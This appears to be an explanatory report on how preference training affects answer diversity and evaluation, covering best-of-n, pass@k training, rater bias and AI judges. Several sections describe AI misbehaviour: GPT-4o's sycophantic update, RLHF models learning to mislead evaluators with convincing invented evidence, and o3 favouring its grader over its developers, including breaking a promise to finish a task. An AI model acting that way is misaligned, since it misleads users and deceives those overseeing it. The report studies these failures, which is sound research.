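On some tasks, much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling comes from asking for several answers at once. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 when the model wrote five at a time, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking for all the answers, using questions that have many. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 93% of the possibilities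 and Verbalized Sampling covered 87%. With an 8B Llama model, Verbalized Sampling covered slightly more than the simple request.

### What narrowing costs when a developer also searches

Best-of-n helps only when the answers it draws differ in quality. Suppose an SFT model's answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and RLHF raises the average to 1 but halves the standard deviation. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen answer for a perfect scorer and for one whose scores correlate with quality at 0.4.

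| Answers drawn (n) | SFT, perfect scorer | RLHF, perfect scorer | SFT, weak scorer | RLHF, weak scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 | 0.71 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 | 0.94 | 1.47 |

With the perfect scorer, the SFT model pulls ahead somewhere between 16 and 64 answers, much as base models do on pass@k, but with the weak scorer it would still be behind after a million. Narrowing therefore does the most harm where checking is reliable, as in formal proof.

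But if RLHF raises the average by only 0.4, the SFT model does better at n = 64 even with the weak scorer, by 0.94 to 0.87. This roughly matches WebGPT, where reinforcement learning added little to best-of-64. The assumption that training halves the spread in quality is invented, and measures of variety in wording don't show the true figure, because a model could vary its phrasing less without its answers becoming more equal in quality.

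Kirk and colleagues suggest using an SFT model when drawing many answers and selecting from them. In their tests, best-of-16 from the SFT model beat a single RLHF answer on summarization but lost to it on instruction following. For mathematics, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that search is most useful on problems a model solves occasionally. If training makes those problems unsolvable for the model, search becomes less useful even as pass@1 improves.

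### Training a model for many attempts

Developers can instead train for the number of attempts they plan to use. With a perfect checker, the success rate of best-of-k is exactly pass@k, so each problem should be weighted by k · (1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Since p is unknown, Chen and colleagues estimate its likely range from eight attempts, assuming beforehand that all success rates are equally likely. For k = 16, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0, one with a single success gets 2.1, one with two gets 0.66 and one with three gets 0.19. Their method ignores problems with four or more successes.

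The next table compares this method with ordinary weighting. Every trained version puts more emphasis on avoiding failed solutions than on repeating successful ones. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Model | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 28.5%, 78.5% | 24.4%, 80.9% | 7.4%, 53.3% |
| Ordinary weighting, 20 passes | 38.5%, 73.7% | 38.9%, 77.9% | 9.7%, 53.3% |
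| Ordinary weighting, 5 passes | 36.3%, 77.4% | 36.0%, 79.4% | 9.1%, 53.3% |
| Weighting for pass@16 | 37.1%, 78.5% | 37.1%, 81.1% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

On the first two benchmarks, the new weighting kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided the loss in pass@256, but it hardly raised pass@256 above the base model's. The ten-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. Simply stopping after five passes recovered much of the loss, but it lowered pass@1 by two or three points on the first two benchmarks.

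*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) adds random noise to the model's weights while it generates training attempts, to find more varied solutions. In tests on the same 7B model, the method gave higher pass@k than standard GRPO when k was large. Its simplest version lowered pass@k when k was small, so a developer whose users see only one answer would be better off without that version.

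## When raters approve of answers that are not better

Raters slightly prefer familiar wording, which can make a model's answers repetitive. They also prefer agreement, which contributed to a more visible failure in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The new version was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that pursue human approval instead of giving better answers. But the update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before launch had liked it.

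### The GPT-4o update

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI attributed the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave details of the training on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

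A small change in the weights of reward signals can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal but two points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has 30% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. In the ideal RLHF solution with β = 0.1, that shift of 0.3 points multiplies the ratio of the flattering answer's probability to the frank one's by about 20.

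Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

OpenAI's offline tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its trials with a small number of users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The new reward signal measured similar things, so a model trained to win approval could do well in the trials without giving better answers. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the user trials, and later said this was "the wrong call".

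The company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous model the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would put more weight on long-term user satisfaction, which is still a form of approval but gives users more time to find out whether the advice was good.

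### Wrong answers that look right

Convincing mistakes are harder to notice than flattery, which became obvious once millions of people used the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes such mistakes more common by comparing small models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a 7B Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

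The programming task used a 7B DeepSeek-Coder model. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

People then judged the answers without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

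| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

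Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. With the first reward model, readers did worse than chance.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers as the earlier version's. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's arguments in the reading task were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one programming example, its solution passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's solution.

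Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result is less surprising, because a reward for passing simple tests produces programs that pass simple tests. Stroebl and colleagues found similar false positives when they sampled repeatedly against weak tests. The reading result with Chatbot Arena votes is more informative about RLHF in practice, because that reward model learned from ordinary preference data.

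However, the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long, more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters can't fully check an answer, which is common. Raters with more time might have been harder to mislead.

### How much of the gain was length?

Length is an easier bias to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7B Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band, so that a general shift towards longer answers could not explain any gain they found there.

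They also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length. For the WebGPT questions it is 156 tokens, so an answer of exactly that length earns the maximum reward of 1, whatever it contains. Language models simulating human annotators then compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

| Preference data | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
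| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT comparisons | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| StackExchange votes | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (synthetic dialogue) | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length rule did about as well as the learned reward, but the judges' liking for long answers doesn't fully explain this. On the WebGPT questions, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, compared with 100 for the SFT model and 230 for standard PPO. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced a higher average, 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Training on length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length by being more descriptive.

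The experiment is better evidence about weak reward models than about RLHF in general. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of human choices correctly. Balancing its training data by length lowered its accuracy to 52.6%, so it had learned little apart from length. These models had no web browser, and the results don't show that OpenAI's original WebGPT won because of length.

Some of the extra length was also unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards during training on the WebGPT data cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. The simulated judges still chose the shorter answers over standard PPO's 49% of the time.

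A leaderboard based on users' votes can correct for length or formatting by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ · (s_A − s_B))

Here s measures a style feature, such as length, and γ is its estimated effect across all votes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The corrected lead is 0.11, or a win rate of 53%.

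The correction can penalize answers that are longer because they contain useful detail. It also accounts only for features that someone has measured. Counting words or bullet points, for example, would not reveal the invented evidence in the reading experiment.

### Why more raters can't remove a shared bias

Raters also disagree with one another, which limits how large a measured win rate can be. If each rater picks the truly better answer with probability q and their errors are independent, two raters agree with probability

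q² + (1 − q)²

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a q of about 84%. If one model's answers are truly better in a share w of comparisons, single raters will report a win rate of

1/2 + (2q − 1)(w − 1/2)

With q at 84%, the factor 2q − 1 is 0.68, so rater errors shrink a win rate's margin above 50% by about a third. A true win rate of 75% is measured as 67%, and one of 100% as 84%. Detecting a small lead takes about 2.2 times as many comparisons as it would with raters who never erred.

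InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 was about as high as this simple model allows. Raters make fewer mistakes when one answer is plainly better, so win rates can exceed this limit. But a win rate in the mid-80s may still greatly understate the true advantage.

A majority vote among several raters of the same pair cancels their independent errors, but not a bias they all share. Suppose two models are equally good, but in 20% of comparisons model A's answer is worse and so convincing that everyone prefers it. In the remaining comparisons, raters are right 84% of the time. The table compares this with a case where raters make only independent errors and A is actually better 75% of the time.

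| Case | True win rate | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Very many raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | 75% | 67% | 71% | 73% | 75% |
| Noise and shared bias | 50% | 67% | 69% | 69% | 70% |

With one rater per comparison, the two cases look identical. Adding raters brings the first measurement to the true value but moves the second further from it, because averaging removes noise that had masked part of the bias.

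With enough training comparisons, a reward model can average out raters' random mistakes, but more comparisons from the same kind of rater only make it reproduce their shared bias more precisely. Finding that bias requires different evidence, such as an untimed expert review or a test of whether the answer is correct.

### Can AI judges do better?

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and developers can afford to run it many times. Repeated runs reduce random variation, but they can't supply judgment that the model lacks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judgment on proposals for AI safety research, where no program can check which proposal is better.

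Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 AI models, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Other researchers' scores agreed with the researcher's preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

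Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about five points, so the best of 19 guessers would score nearly 60% on average. Better evidence is that longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats.

Baig and colleagues found specific faults that might be correctable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, the model was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from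 the same question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons. The higher figure of 77% applies to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better to a confident researcher. Most ordinary pairs had no reliable human label for testing an AI judge. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so more careful reading might have produced better labels.

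Models do much better at research judgment when experiments provide a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike the proposals in TASTE, these problems let models learn from each result and try again.

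### When the trained model aims at its judge

A policy trained with an AI judge as its reward may learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of the model from each stage on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then measured

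grader gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when the leadership wants it

If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero. Setting the two authorities against each other also helps rule out that the documents only made one coding style more familiar.

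The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. In comparisons without a grader, such as users versus OpenAI's leadership, the average gap stayed near zero. The late-stage model's honesty also depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. In one test, completing a coding task required breaking an explicit promise not to use a certain tool, and the model's behaviour depended on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded completion at any cost.

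Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit faulty rewards. That version's average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results give developers a reason not to evaluate a model with the same judge that trained it, or with one that rewards the same things. They do not measure how much a normal evaluation overstates quality, because the beliefs were artificial and the o3 versions were taken before safety training.

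### Helping people judge

The alternative to replacing human raters is to help them. Wen and colleagues list methods researchers have tried, including dividing a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a model write critiques of an answer, and having models debate it. Rubrics similarly divide a judgment into smaller parts. All of these aim to give a rater with little time more of the information that an untimed expert would have.

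The potential benefit of a critic is large. Suppose half of a model's programs are right, and evaluators approve all of those along with 47.9% of the wrong ones, the rate after RLHF in the programming experiment. Then 68% of the approved programs are right. If a critic exposed half of the wrong programs that evaluators would have approved, that figure would rise to 81%. It would still be 79% if the critic also led evaluators to reject a tenth of the right programs.

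Human discussion in TASTE gives limited support for assisted judgment. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 59% before it to 68% afterwards, but each figure rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the difference could be chance. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. If discussion helped, it was by making confidence a better guide to which judgments to trust, since overall agreement did not improve.

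Assistance for raters also has to work on the mistakes that training makes convincing. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at identifying flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the mistakes of a model trained with ordinary RLHF, the detector did little better than guessing. Critique systems could fail in the same way if developers test them only on planted errors. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of assisted evaluation had not tested subtle, misleading errors.
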